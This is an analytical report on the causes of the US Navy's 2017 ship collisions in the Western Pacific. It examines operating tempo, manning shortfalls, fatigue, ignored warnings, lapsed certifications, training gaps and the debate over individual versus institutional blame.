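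The repair yard at Yokosuka was already falling behind. Its workload had grown by more than 15 percent since 2012, while its capacity had grown by 10 percent. The ships were old, the Navy was installing more complicated upgrades, and the yard had more ships to maintain. Newly hired workers took time to become fully productive, and the yard had lost experienced people because of past limits on how long American employees could stay overseas. As major repairs overran, the ships had less time for training.

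Between these long yard periods, the Navy scheduled shorter ones for routine work. It rescheduled, shortened or cancelled 10 of the 18 planned for Japan-based ships in fiscal year 2016 (56 percent) and 6 of 16 in fiscal year 2017 (38 percent), so by this measure the pressure eased somewhat in the year of the collisions. Crews did some of the postponed work in whatever gaps appeared, but Davidson's team considered this less efficient because the ship's schedule was uncertain.

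Operational demands also led to the cancellation of 84 training events for Japan-based ships. The reviewers gave no total for comparison, so the figure doesn't show what share of training was lost. The rate of completed certifications fell steeply over the same years.

Meanwhile, the Japan-based ships lost an advantage in personnel. Navy planners measure "fill," the share of a ship's posts that have someone in them, and "fit," the share held by someone with the right level of experience. Both had been 95 percent for ships in Japan and 90 percent for ships deploying from the United States. Between 2014 and 2016 the Navy added sailors to the fleet and set 92 percent fit and 95 percent fill for all these ships. A destroyer in Japan kept the same number of sailors, but seven or eight might not have the experience their posts called for. The change was a reasonable way to share scarce sailors,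 but it came as the Japan-based ships were getting busier.

The Navy did not maintain even that standard. Sailors from a large 2013 intake were finishing their sea tours, recruitment was lower in 2016, and the Navy had not budgeted enough for personnel. Unfilled posts at sea rose from 1,546 in March 2016 to 6,592 a year later.

The Navy covered some such gaps by borrowing sailors from ships under repair. Between 1 May 2017 and the end of the review that October, it lent 49 sailors in certain specialties to other Japan-based ships that were about to deploy. Many of those ships could not otherwise have met the requirements for sailing. The borrowed sailors gained experience at sea but lost time for school or rest, and their own ships had fewer people to do the work in the yard.

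### Working hours and sleep

The Navy decides how many sailors a ship needs by assuming a standard work week. For ships in operation, it assumed 13 hours of work a day. An analysis reported by Davidson's team compared the hours in the standard with how sailors spent their time:

| Use of time | Difference from the standard |
| --- | --- |
| Inspections, assemblies, sick call and similar duties | 64% more |
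| Training and drills | 58% more |
| Standing watch | 29% more |
| Sleep | 28% less |
| Meals | 37% less |
| Personal time and Sundays | 51% less |

If the standard allows eight hours of sleep a night, a shortfall of 28 percent leaves about five and three-quarter hours.

Sailors spent more time than planned on training while the Navy was cancelling training events. The two figures probably measure different things. The sailors' hours would include any drill or lecture aboard, while the cancellations covered only scheduled events. A crew could therefore train for long hours and still miss the exercises it most needed.

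Outside checks also took up time. A surface ship could receive as many as 238 inspection, certification and assistance visits in a 36-month cycle, or about three every two weeks. Davidson's team thought the visits did not consistently show captains or their superiors what a crew could do.

In surveys by the Defense Equal Opportunity Management Institute, a Pentagon body that measures morale, crews on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan complained of exhaustion, high stress or lack of sleep. The same complaint from nearly every ship is harder to dismiss than ordinary grumbling about hours. Witnesses from the John S. McCain told investigators that fatigue had hurt the crew's morale. At a naval conference in January 2018, young officers from the Japan-based ships described long hours and having to train and operate at the same time. According to Courtney, who recounted the discussion at the House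 Armed Services Committee hearing, one officer looked back on a deployment with few incidents and asked, "Are we good at this or are we just lucky?"

### The Balisle report

The Navy had known about much of this since early 2010, when a panel under retired Vice Admiral Phillip Balisle reported on the condition of the surface fleet. The panel concluded that a decade of cost-saving measures had directly contributed to declining readiness. It blamed the combined effect of smaller crews, a longer assumed work week and shorter courses for new officers. Each change was justified on budget grounds, but the same sailors had to cope with all three.

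The panel told the Navy to immediately increase the crews of the affected ships to 110 percent of their authorized size, because about 8 percent of sailors were always unavailable. It also asked for longer repair periods, more money for maintenance and regular assessments by outsiders.

The Navy acted on much of this. It restored about 2,200 posts on ships and about 320 in the training groups that prepare crews for certification. Ship maintenance funding rose by about $500 million between fiscal years 2010 and 2012. Planners also dropped a rule that had limited repair periods to nine weeks at a pier or twelve in dry dock. The Navy's inspectors graded 55 percent of the areas they examined as satisfactory in fiscal years 2007 to 2010, and 75 percent in 2011 to 2016. Navy staff constructed this comparison afterward because the inspectors had meanwhile stopped giving an overall pass or fail,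 but it suggests some improvement.

The panel also recommended that ships change their daily routines to make more time for maintenance, but the Navy issued no formal guidance on this. For a couple of the measures it did adopt, the Navy set no criteria for judging whether they worked. Davidson's team concluded in 2017 that the response had been at least partly effective, but the team did not examine the individual actions in detail.

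So the Navy did not ignore Balisle. But the panel's advice concerned the surface force as a whole, and part of it probably tightened the schedule in Japan, where the extra weeks needed to repair old ships came out of the time for missions or practice.

### From Copeman's speech to the GAO's reports

ProPublica's *Years of Warnings, Then Death and Disaster* (Faturechi, Rose and Miller, 2019) reports that in January 2013 Vice Admiral Thomas Copeman, who commanded the surface forces, told a Navy symposium that officers aboard ships were asking him for more sailors, and better trained ones, to operate and maintain their equipment. Balisle had described the same problems nearly three years earlier, but this time the warning came from the officer responsible for training and equipping the ships.

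In the same year, however, senior leaders received a safety briefing that found "no apparent correlation between training or lack of training opportunity" and a rise in accidents. Davidson's team later reexamined the data and found that crude analysis had produced misleading trends. The number of accidents had also been falling slowly in the years before 2017, which helped make leaders feel safe.

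Civilian researchers and auditors also raised related concerns. In 2011 the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the Navy, warned that decisions made outside the training organization were severely limiting the Navy's ability to train people for their missions. Two years later it examined why sailors had so little unscheduled time and recommended a thorough study of their regular duties between deployments.

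In September 2012, the GAO asked the Navy to assess what might cause its new strategy for improving surface ship readiness to fail, including high operating tempo and a shortage of people. The Under Secretary of Defense replied that such an assessment was "neither necessary nor desirable" because existing processes were enough. In 2017, after both fatal collisions, Navy staff updated the record for Davidson and wrote that they agreed with that answer.

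In May 2015 the GAO warned that the pace of operations for Navy ships based overseas was limiting their training and maintenance. It asked the Navy to adopt an operating schedule that these ships could sustain. It also asked the Navy to assess the long-term costs and risks of relying more heavily on overseas bases, and to reconsider its plans based on the results.

An Assistant Secretary of the Navy answered that month that the Navy was already putting its overseas ships on a new schedule and would carry out the risk assessment. By 2017 Navy staff described the new schedule as in place, but the one they cited for Japan was the 24-month cycle, which set aside no time for training. For the risk assessment, they pointed to the yearly process the Navy already used to decide where to base its ships. They also wrote that regular inspections and certifications kept overseas crews proficient. Davidson's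 team printed this reply in an appendix to its review, which found that nearly every Japan-based ship had a lapsed certification.

The 2015 warning is the hardest of these to dismiss. It was public and specifically about ships based overseas, and the auditors gained nothing by exaggerating. It also casts doubt on part of the Navy's explanation, the claim by Davidson's team that the Japan-based ships had been enough to meet demand until missions increased in 2015. The auditors finished their work before most of that increase, and they had already found crews training in the gaps between missions. The extra missions seem more likely to have overloaded a schedule that was already short of training time.

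The GAO reported on overrunning repairs in May 2016. In May 2017 it asked the Navy to reconsider the standard work week and to count crews' work in port. Navy staff replied that they had adjusted the work week about two years earlier and had begun studying work in port, starting with destroyers. The Fitzgerald collided a month after the May 2017 report. Davidson's team concluded that the Navy's response to the reports by the GAO and the Center for Naval Analyses had "not been fully effective in creating a lasting change."

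### The Antietam and the Lake Champlain

Two accidents earlier in 2017 were a different kind of warning to the Navy. On 31 January the cruiser Antietam left her berth at Yokosuka to anchor in Tokyo Bay and take on supplies. Her officers had noted the strong wind and current in their plan but did not allow for them on the approach. The captain thought the ship was 50 to 75 yards from the planned spot when he ordered the anchor dropped, but she was 114 yards away.

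The anchor went down late because someone had put a retaining pin in backward. The crew then let out less than half the chain needed to hold the ship in those conditions. As the ship drifted toward a shoal, the captain decided to raise the anchor and try again. He was worried about damaging the sonar dome under the bow, so he waited until the anchor was up before using the engines, and both propellers hit the bottom. Members of the watch later described their sleep as fair to poor.

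The cruiser Lake Champlain was escorting an aircraft carrier on 9 May when she collided with the Nam Yang 502, a South Korean fishing vessel. Her watchstanders had tracked the vessel on and off for more than an hour as it held a steady course and speed. The bridge and Combat Information Center teams disagreed about where it was and whether their planned maneuvers were safe. When the cruiser turned to keep her place near the carrier, she crossed in front of the fishing vessel, which hit her port side. The bridge crew had tried to reach the Nam Yang 502 by radio and whistle a few minutes earlier, but its radio was not working properly.

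The team in the cruiser Lake Champlain's Combat Information Center had not kept its log of nearby ships for several days, though some of its sailors believed it was doing so. The cruiser's home port was San Diego, so the readiness cycle for ships based in Japan cannot explain her collision, and some of the weaknesses in watchkeeping evidently went beyond those ships.

Nobody died in either accident. The Navy investigated them separately, as it had done with other major accidents over the previous decade, and looked for lessons that individual ships could apply. Davidson's team found that the Navy usually responded to accidents by pausing operations, holding an inquiry and listing corrections, and that performance then improved for a time. The Navy ordered a review of the training and scheduling behind the accidents only in August, after the John S. McCain's collision. Because the Antietam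 was still under repair that summer, three of her sailors were aboard the John S. McCain to gain time at sea toward their qualifications.

### Aucoin's requests and the Navy's reply

Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, a former fighter squadron commander, took charge of the Seventh Fleet in 2015. According to Faturechi and colleagues, he found conditions that alarmed and angered him, including a shortage of sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see*, a blog post on the ProPublica findings, says he repeatedly asked his superiors for more sailors, more ships and more time to train. In this account, they ignored him, and the Navy fired him after the collisions.

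This fits poorly with the findings of Davidson's team. They wrote that nobody ranked the missions properly, so the Navy had generally neither requested nor assigned extra ships for the region. They also faulted the Seventh Fleet's headquarters, which Aucoin led, for letting the scheduling conferences lapse and failing to prioritize missions. The decisions to use ships without full certification were effectively made under his authority.

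Both sides had something to protect. Aucoin had lost his command, and Davidson ran one of the headquarters responsible for preparing ships in the United States, where any extra ships would probably have come from. Their accounts may also be compatible, since Aucoin could have pressed his superiors for help without anyone sending a formal request through the Joint Staff. His complaint is believable because Balisle, Copeman and the GAO had described similar problems, and because the figures collected by Davidson's team show how overstretched the ships were. But even if he asked for help, his staff still had a duty to rank their existing missions, and dropping the conferences made it harder for anyone above them to see how another mission would affect the ships.

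In its 2017 review, the Navy formally replied that headquarters had data showing a decline in readiness but did not recognize how the risks were adding up. The ships had kept completing their missions, which made earlier decisions look sound. The reviewers defended the Navy's "can-do" attitude as valuable in war but wrote that it should never mean "must-do." But crews in Japan told the reviewers in interviews that they believed their captains could not refuse a mission, whatever it did to the ship.

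In 2019 ProPublica reported on remarks Davidson had made in San Diego about replacing those who were not ready. Through a spokesman, Davidson said that people might have misinterpreted him. He said he had meant only that the Navy would replace a ship that was unfit to sail with one that was fit, and that nobody would lose a job for responsibly raising safety concerns.

At the congressional hearing in January 2018, Representative Madeleine Bordallo said captains needed to be able to object to a mission without ending their careers. Joe Wilson, who chaired the hearing, noted that the Navy had just announced further action against people aboard the two destroyers, but complained that it was not holding to account the senior officers who had left ships without major repairs, or those who had repeatedly approved waivers for expired certifications.

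## How did lapsed certifications and untested qualifications become routine?

The waivers Wilson complained about depended on the Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, the form a captain filled in when his ship could not renew a certification on time. By 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan was sailing with at least one such plan.

### What captains wrote on the form

A Yokosuka destroyer's surface warfare certification might expire while she was on patrol. Her captain would then file a plan that listed too little time to train as the cause and a new training date as the remedy. Headquarters would accept the plan, and the destroyer would leave on her next mission. The U.S. Navy's reviewers under Admiral Davidson found this cause and remedy in almost every plan for the Yokosuka ships.

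Rescheduling training did not help a crew that sailed before the new date. The form also asked for measures that could have helped immediately, but captains mostly used it to report which training they had missed or which people they lacked, and when they hoped to catch up. Davidson's team wrote that the process had become "an administrative acknowledgement of the expired certifications."

There was also little reason to trust the date, because the schedule for Japan-based ships set aside no time for training. A captain who promised exercises in October was counting on a gap that another mission could fill. According to Pendleton, Pacific Fleet officials told the GAO's auditors in August 2017 that the new schedules promised in 2015 were still under review for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan. In June 2017, more than two-thirds of the expired certifications on those ships had been out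 of date for at least five months. Their captains must have either set distant dates or missed the ones they set.

Even a conscientious captain could report only the weaknesses he knew about. When the Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examined surface ships' equipment, crews had recorded on average only 18 percent of the faults that inspectors found. The Navy had no equivalent measure of how well crews operated their equipment, but Davidson's team thought the size of the gap suggested that many crews did not know their systems well. A captain's knowledge of his watch teams' weaknesses may have been just as incomplete.

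### Who could send the ship anyway

In effect, the commander of the Seventh Fleet decided whether to use an uncertified ship, as part of his general authority to assign tasks to the ships under his control. But his headquarters had also cut training time at Yokosuka to meet the demand for missions. When a captain wrote that his crew had had no time to train, the cause was often the fleet staff's own scheduling. Accepting his plan caused the staff no immediate trouble, while rejecting it would have required them to take the ship off its assigned mission or ask for another ship.

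The Pacific Fleet, one level up, had the same conflict of interest. Davidson's team found that no independent organization oversaw certification to make sure standards held.

One argument for giving a single commander both jobs is that he knows how risky it would be to cancel a missile defense patrol, and with North Korea testing missiles that risk could be high. A training command thousands of miles away might insist on an exercise that mattered less. But the commander can only weigh the risk of canceling a patrol against the risk of sending an unready ship if he knows how large both are. The reviewers found that the fleet made these decisions without fully understanding how ready its ships were, and that it relied too heavily on having an accepted plan. It left the captains to carry out their missions with whatever precautions they thought appropriate, so a captain who had reported a risk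 to his superiors could end up managing it alone.

Davidson's team had so little confidence in the existing plans that it recommended cancelling all of them until the Navy had assessed every Japan-based ship.

### How many certifications had expired

The published figures look inconsistent mainly because they measure different things. The U.S. Navy's reviewers counted completed certifications across all the forces based in Japan, which fell from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016. Pendleton counted expired certifications for only the cruisers and destroyers, and reported a rise from 7 percent in January 2015 to 37 percent in June 2017.

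If every uncompleted certification counts as missing, the Navy's figures become 7 percent in 2014 and 38 percent in 2016, almost the same as the auditors'. The Strategic Readiness Review cited the GAO for a rise from 6 percent in 2015 to nearly 40 percent in 2017. The later figure is evidently the 37 percent, rounded up. For the earlier one, Pendleton's 7 percent is safer because he gave the month and said which ships it covered.

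The similar results also suggest that most of the decline had taken place by the end of 2016, during the same two years in which the average number of days under way rose by 40 percent. The rate then seems to have changed little in the months before the Fitzgerald's collision. The comparison is rough because the Navy's count also included other Japan-based forces, such as the amphibious ships and minesweepers at Sasebo.

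Some news reports confused the share of certifications with the share of ships. gCaptain's *Over a Third of U.S. Navy Ships in Pacific Lack Training Certification* reported that 37 percent of the cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications, and dated the earlier figure to May 2015, when the GAO published its report. CNN (2017) obtained a GAO analysis showing that eight of the 11 ships, far more than 37 percent, had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. TMJ4's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific fleet*, a version of the same story, added that the most common reason given was the operational schedule, which matches what the captains had been writing on their forms.

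Equipment may have been another obstacle, since a crew was not supposed to move past the first stage of certification until everything it needed was working. Pendleton's testimony shows that reports of broken or degraded equipment rose from a daily average of about 14 in 2009 to 29 in 2014 on ships based overseas, and from about 16 to 26 on ships based in the United States. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reports that he also described a growing number of maintenance waivers at a House hearing that September.

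At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 September 2017, one senator said the 37 percent figure left him "deeply concerned."

### The certifications that were still valid

All four ships held a current navigation certification when they had their accidents in 2017, and assessors had earlier found each one safe for basic navigation. The Antietam was also certified in seamanship when she damaged her propellers. All four lacked a current surface warfare certification, which had expired between nine and seventeen months earlier.

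One of the four, the Lake Champlain, was on deployment from San Diego. It must have left without a current surface warfare certification unless it had already been away for nine months. Navy officials had told the GAO that US-based crews sailed fully certified with few exceptions, so either the ship was one of those exceptions or there were more of them than the officials thought.

A current surface warfare certification might have helped a little. Assessors did not directly grade teamwork between the bridge and the Combat Information Center, but a crew could hardly pass the certification's more advanced exercises without some. Davidson's team thought the lapse had removed a partial check on weaknesses that the basic navigation tests missed. The team did not say how many other ships with the same lapse had no accident. With more than a third of certifications expired, there were probably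 several, so the lapse cannot by itself explain why these four ships had accidents.

The table compares what the navigation certification covered with what each crew had to do on the day of its accident.

| Ship | What the crew had to do | Part of the navigation certification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antietam | Anchor at a planned spot | Yes |
| Lake Champlain | Keep track of a fishing vessel while maneuvering near a carrier | No |
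| Fitzgerald | Keep track of several ships crossing her path | No |
| John S. McCain | Respond to an apparent loss of steering | No |

Three of the crews failed at tasks the certification did not test. The certification did cover the task the Antietam's crew failed at, but possibly in easier conditions than the strong wind and current they faced.

### How assessors checked a crew

For the first outside check, staff from the ship's squadron rode aboard and watched the crew navigate in confined waters and low visibility. They did not have to watch a bridge team work without the captain and the executive officer, although any captain spends part of each day off the bridge. When the Fitzgerald collided, both officers had gone to their cabins for the night. When the Lake Champlain collided, the captain had flown to the aircraft carrier for a meeting and the executive officer was in her stateroom.

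The squadrons were also short of people who could assess a ship's navigation. The U.S. Navy did not require the senior quartermaster on the assessment team to have trained on the navigation and steering systems of the ship being assessed. For the Antietam and the Lake Champlain, the squadrons had no qualified assessors available, so the Afloat Training Group carried out the squadron's check as well as its own. The three-week course for officers about to take command of a squadron did not teach them how to assess a ship's navigation during these checks.

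Assessors filled in a yes-or-no checklist and had little guidance on how to turn the answers into an overall judgment useful to the crew. The checklist had no standard for how well sailors used radar, electronic charts or the identification signals from merchant ships. A crew could have all of this equipment switched on and still use it poorly, as the watch in the Fitzgerald's Combat Information Center showed.

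The Afloat Training Group's certification had similar gaps. Its classroom sessions on navigation were only for quartermasters, not officers of the deck or anyone from the Combat Information Center. The exercises did not cover tracking other ships, using radar effectively, handling equipment failures on the bridge or managing the watch list. A bridge team could get satisfactory grades even if it worked badly with the Combat Information Center, or if an officer could not work out another ship's course on paper.

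In Yokosuka, the Navy also compressed the checks to get destroyers back to operations sooner. The squadron's assessors rode the ship on the first day of sea trials, and the trainers held their final certification event at the end of the same trip. The crew had only those few days to relearn what it had forgotten during months in the yard. Davidson's team judged this ineffective. Three of the four ships that had accidents in 2017 had recently come out of major maintenance with shortened training and checks.

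Training ashore could not make up the difference. The bridge simulators had no Combat Information Center and could not reproduce the different steering and throttle controls installed across the fleet, so the John S. McCain's helmsmen could not have used them to practice the transfer of controls that went wrong. The required simulator courses were for officers and did not have to include the enlisted sailors who stood watch with them. The Coast Guard had once certified the course in bridge teamwork, but the Navy left that certification out of a new contract for the simulators at its main bases.

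### The Fitzgerald's assessment in February 2017

Four months before the collision, trainers from the Afloat Training Group assessed the Fitzgerald's navigation. In handwritten comments on most of the exercises, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations. They also noted that the crew had trouble fixing the ship's position accurately and on time. They found that the crew had spent too little time in the simulator, that nobody had reviewed the standing orders and night orders, and that the ship was not following several requirements in the Navy's navigation manual.

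None of this appeared in the report's summary. The trainers noted that the crew had corrected the problems on the spot or would deal with them in later training. Davidson's team reviewed the sheets after the collision and thought the comments together showed that the crew was not keeping up basic standards of navigation, though the trainers' explanation may have seemed fair for any single item.

The captain in command on the night of the collision took over in May. If he read only the summary, he would not have known about these criticisms. He already knew that his teams were inexperienced, but the notes described a more specific problem, the bridge's poor communication with other stations.

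Members of visiting teams gave the reviewers a plausible explanation for such omissions. They said they wanted to help crews and avoid "putting Sailors on report" before the sailors had a chance to improve, so they gave their most candid advice to the chief petty officer or other senior sailor in charge of the equipment. This was understandable, but it kept the bad news from the captain and from anyone at headquarters who might have compared ships.

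Some of the visitors also repaired faults, ordered parts and updated the ship's maintenance records, so the ship could pass an inspection that was partly supposed to show whether her crew could manage alone. The same problem arose in a separate certification of navigation equipment by the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships. Over two years, its inspectors found an average of 35 faults per ship on a sample of 40 cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers. Crews and inspectors cleared all the high-risk faults, but 18 faults were still outstanding when the certification ended. On 24 submarines with the same basic navigation equipment, the average fell from six faults to one. The Navy's experts thought the submarines did better because the same technicians operated and maintained the equipment, and worked to higher standards.

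### How officers learned to stand watch

When the Navy certified a ship, it also assumed that her watchstanders were competent, but it had little evidence beyond their signed qualification booklets. In each of the four accidents, people held the right qualifications but could not do the work safely.

For surface officers, the problem began in 2003, when the Navy replaced their training course in Newport, Rhode Island, with compact discs. The course had started in 1970 at six weeks and had grown to 16 weeks by 1975. Until 1993, students also spent two eight-hour sessions handling small training vessels. The discs became known as "SWOS in a Box," after the initials of the Surface Warfare Officers School. New officers were supposed to study them while doing a full-time job and standing watches.

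The Navy brought back an eight-week introductory course in 2012 and added a four-week course in 2014 for officers on their way to a second assignment at sea. In 2016 it extended the two courses to nine and five weeks. Together they lasted 14 weeks, close to the old 16, but officers received only the first nine around the time they joined their first ship. Those nine weeks included 81 hours of classroom work on navigation and ship handling and 32 hours in a simulator.

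Davidson's team found that the nine-week course covered about half the basic knowledge that officers needed for their surface warfare qualification. They had to learn the rest aboard, and how well they learned it depended on the captain and on whoever was available to teach them. Officers took the course when a place was free, so some started as conning officers before they had taken it. The John S. McCain's conning officer had been aboard for two months and had not yet attended.

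The effects of the 2003 decision probably lasted well after the Navy reversed it. By 2017, officers who had started their training on the discs could have served for more than ten years, and many would have been senior enough to teach and qualify newcomers. The reviewers recommended extra instruction in radar plotting, electronic charts and ship identification signals for officers who had qualified without the classroom course.

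Young officers also had to compete for time at the controls. The Navy assigned more of them to its ships than there were posts to fill, because it expected many to leave and would later need enough experienced officers to run departments. All of them had 18 months to earn their surface warfare qualification, which included qualifying as officer of the deck. The reviewers thought this made officers value the qualification more than the skill it was meant to represent. Officers moved to a second ship after two years, often just as they were becoming good at the job.

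The Navy kept no career record of how many watches an officer had stood or how many days she had spent at sea, although merchant officers have to document their sea time before they can advance. Two Navy officers could hold the same qualification even if one had crossed busy straits for months and the other had spent most of her tour in a shipyard. The Navy also did not use its simulators to grade officers rigorously in simulated emergencies before they moved to more senior posts, so a captain had no objective measure of a new officer's ability.

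Test results for merchant officers make it harder to argue that the Navy's qualifications were uniquely poor. The Maritime Institute of Technology and Graduate Studies, a school for civilian mariners, had carried out more than 1,600 assessments of merchant officers' navigation skills. It found that 36 percent turned left when a collision was imminent, as the Fitzgerald did, and 35 percent could not tune their radar properly. The institute could use its results to recommend training for each person it tested, but the Navy had no comparable results for its own officers.

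### What enlisted sailors had to know

The enlisted sailors who supported the officers often had even less schooling. Operations specialists, who track nearby ships from the Combat Information Center, took an introductory course that taught too little about how radar works, and the Navy had no later course to build on it. Those who served as surface warfare coordinator learned to use their ship-tracking consoles entirely on the job. Given this training, the Fitzgerald watch's trouble with a cluttered radar looks less surprising.

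Quartermasters' training had been little better. Before 2013, sailors who transferred into the job from other specialties learned all of it aboard ship, and the introductory course became compulsory only in 2015. The Navy had recently begun sending senior quartermasters to its five-week navigators' course, where for the first time they took the same examination on the collision rules as officers. About 45 percent did not complete the course. The rules examination and basic chart plotting were major reasons, although many of these sailors had been doing navigation work for years.

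### Sailors on loan and new equipment

Davidson's team found that neither the squadrons nor the surface force commanders had a formal policy on which tasks a sailor on temporary loan to a Japan-based ship had to repeat to requalify, how long that should take or who should check. Ships borrowed many sailors to fill gaps in the crew without anyone considering whether they knew the ship's equipment. As a result, two of the sailors from the Antietam could appear on the John S. McCain's watch list as qualified from the day they arrived, without having repeated any of the tasks.

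A ship that borrowed sailors was already short of them, so her captain had little incentive to keep them off watch while they learned. A written minimum for this training would have given the captain a reason to wait and shown headquarters that a borrowed sailor could not fill a vacancy immediately.

The Navy had also not defined when a permanent crew had to requalify after a shipyard changed its equipment. The John S. McCain had received her steering and propulsion controls only in 2016. A sailor who had qualified at the helm before then could have kept the qualification without showing that he could use the new console.

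## Was operating tempo the cause, or did officers and equipment fail?

A captain answers for whatever happens aboard, and the Navy fired the captains of both the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, although neither had written its qualification rules or chosen its steering consoles. Over the next three years, reviewers, accident investigators and retired officers disagreed about how much of the fault lay with the two crews and how much with the schedules, equipment and budgets that others had given them.

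Some of the disagreement is about the word "cause." The U.S. Navy's reviewers under Admiral Davidson called something a causal factor if correcting it would have prevented the accident, and a contributing factor if correcting it might have. They listed 13 such factors common to the year's accidents, including breaches of the navigation rules, poor use of radar, missing logs and tired watchstanders. Operating tempo is not on the list, but they covered it separately in their findings on how headquarters prepared and scheduled ships. They also wrote that decisions at headquarters had played a part in all four accidents, and that headquarters had sent out ships that were not ready to operate safely. In analyzing the accidents, they did not ask whether a slower year would have prevented either collision.

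### The case against the officers

McGrath (2017), in *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries*, made the clearest argument for blaming the people aboard. He had commanded a similar destroyer and did not think the Fitzgerald's watch had faced an unusually hard problem. The officer of the deck had clear rules for giving way and explicit orders to call the captain, and she broke both. McGrath also found it hard to imagine the John S. McCain colliding if the captain had set the sea and anchor detail when his officers advised, because a master helmsman would then have been on deck.

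McGrath accepted that the Japan-based ships were badly overstretched, but he doubted that this caused the two accidents and saw "no smoking gun" connecting them. He wrote that both ships were fully qualified for what they were doing when they collided. He called it "a tall order" to trace an officer's knowing breach of a standing order back to an increase in the Seventh Fleet's missions.

Many of the Davidson team's findings support him. The weather was manageable in all four accidents, and each crew had safely carried out the same kind of operation before. Only the Lake Champlain, which was moving to a new position near an aircraft carrier, was under any outside military pressure. In every case, some people on watch were not on the approved watch list and others were away from their posts. Just before the Lake Champlain's collision, two junior sailors took over from four sailors senior to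 them who wanted to eat. Crews had made such swaps before without permission, and a captain can stop them without asking headquarters for more time in port. NTSB investigators called the Fitzgerald officer's plan to report the ACX Crystal only after the fact "troubling."

McGrath said the ships were fully qualified, but the navigation certification did not test whether a crew could track several ships at once or deal with an apparent loss of steering. Individual failure also explains one bad decision better than it explains a whole watch that did not work together. The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck had six people on the bridge and 20 in the Combat Information Center to support her, but the two groups barely spoke. The tactical action officer told investigators that the watch did not normally discuss the route or the likely traffic.

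Before they can get a license, merchant officers have to complete formal training in bridge resource management, which teaches a team to use all its people, instruments and information. The NTSB recommended that the Navy revise its own course. It also thought the Fitzgerald's captain should have put a more experienced officer on the bridge for that stretch of the route, although his watch met the Navy's manning policy.

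In a commentary for the U.S. Naval Institute, Captain Eyer, who had commanded three cruisers, asked how a bridge team could be unable to use a radar effectively and how nobody in the John S. McCain's pilothouse seemed to understand the helm and lee helm. He thought the Navy's published collision reports, which he called "highly filtered," had left such questions unanswered. Four ships under four captains showed similar weaknesses within eight months, so four separate cases of poor leadership are an unlikely explanation. But the common cause could have been poor training across the surface force, which would have weakened crews' performance at any tempo.

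### Dismissals and courts-martial

By McGrath's count, the collisions had ended almost ten careers by early November 2017. The commanders of the Pacific Fleet and the surface forces were to retire early. The Navy had removed the commanders of the Seventh Fleet, the carrier strike group and the destroyer squadron, along with the captain and executive officer of each ship. In January 2018, according to a post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, the surface force commander, Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, was about to leave even sooner than planned.

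On 1 November 2017 the Navy announced that Admiral James Caldwell would decide on disciplinary action for both collisions. The charges against the two captains in January included dereliction of duty, hazarding a vessel and negligent homicide.

Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the former captain of the John S. McCain, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in May 2018, as did Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler of the same ship and Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck. Commander Bryce Benson, the Fitzgerald's captain, and Lieutenant Natalie Combs, its tactical action officer, did not plead guilty. In April 2019 the Navy dropped the charges against both, and the Secretary of the Navy issued them letters of censure instead.

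No court convicted anyone of homicide. None of the five cases reached a contested trial, so no court had to decide how far the Navy's scheduling and training excused the people on watch. The guilty pleas establish that three people failed in their duties, which hardly anyone disputed, but not why so many of the people around them failed too.

### The case against the institution

The Strategic Readiness Review took nearly the opposite view from McGrath's. Bayer and Roughead wrote, in a passage quoted by Defense News, that the readiness problems were "not traceable to any single policy or leadership decision." They blamed the combined effect of well-meant decisions, each of which made the Navy more efficient or more available in the short term. They thought headquarters had grown so much that staff jobs now counted heavily toward promotion, which kept surface officers from gaining experience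 at sea.

The NTSB also blamed the Navy as an institution, though more for the John S. McCain's collision than for the Fitzgerald's. It inferred from the Fitzgerald crew's decisions on the night of the collision that the Navy's checks on the ship's procedures and watch qualifications needed review. That inference is weak, because a crew can make terrible decisions even after a sound inspection. The trainers' handwritten criticisms from February 2017, which were left out of the summary of their report, are better evidence that oversight had failed.

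Bayer and Roughead agreed with Davidson that it was unclear who was responsible for readiness in Japan, but disagreed about the remedy. Davidson's team wanted a permanent headquarters, Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, to maintain, train and certify the Japan-based ships. Bayer and Roughead opposed it because they thought another staff would add to the "ambiguous and conflicting authorities." Navy Secretary Richard Spencer, who had received both recommendations, admitted that the new command "didn't dovetail perfectly" with the call for less bureaucracy. A new headquarters could protect training time only if existing headquarters gave up some of their authority.

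The more widespread the problems were among surface ships, the less the schedule in Japan can explain them. McGrath complained that Davidson's team had left unclear whether the problems were confined to Japan. Eyer was sure they were not, and wrote that the Navy had given surface ships everywhere too little training, maintenance and money for almost two decades. As an example, he said the crew of the destroyer Nitze had been unable to use the ship's radar successfully in October 2016, and so could not detect incoming missiles.

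### Did the reviews spare senior leaders?

The National Interest's essay on the Strategic Readiness Review found the review useful on the whole but evasive about responsibility. When the Navy fires a ship's captain, it usually cites a "loss of confidence" in his ability to command. The essay called for the same standard for the people who had written the policies or let them slip, and argued that phrases like "institutional deficiencies" hid the fact that particular people had made particular decisions.

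He went too far when he wrote that the Navy seemed to lose confidence only in relatively junior people, since three-star and four-star admirals also lost their posts that year. But removing an admiral is not the same as examining his decisions, and neither Davidson nor Bayer and Roughead published an account of which commander had accepted which mission with which ship, and what he knew about the crew at the time. Such an account would have helped a commander's successor more than knowing that his predecessor had retired.

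The demand for ships came from Pacific Command, under Admiral Harry Harris, and ultimately from the Secretary of Defense. McGrath thought these more senior leaders were responsible for making sure that the ships they asked for were ready. He faulted Davidson's team for not discussing whether those leaders had known of the strain or tried to relieve it. A Navy admiral was badly placed to criticize the Secretary of Defense, which may explain the omission, but the inquiry left out the people best able to reduce the number of missions.

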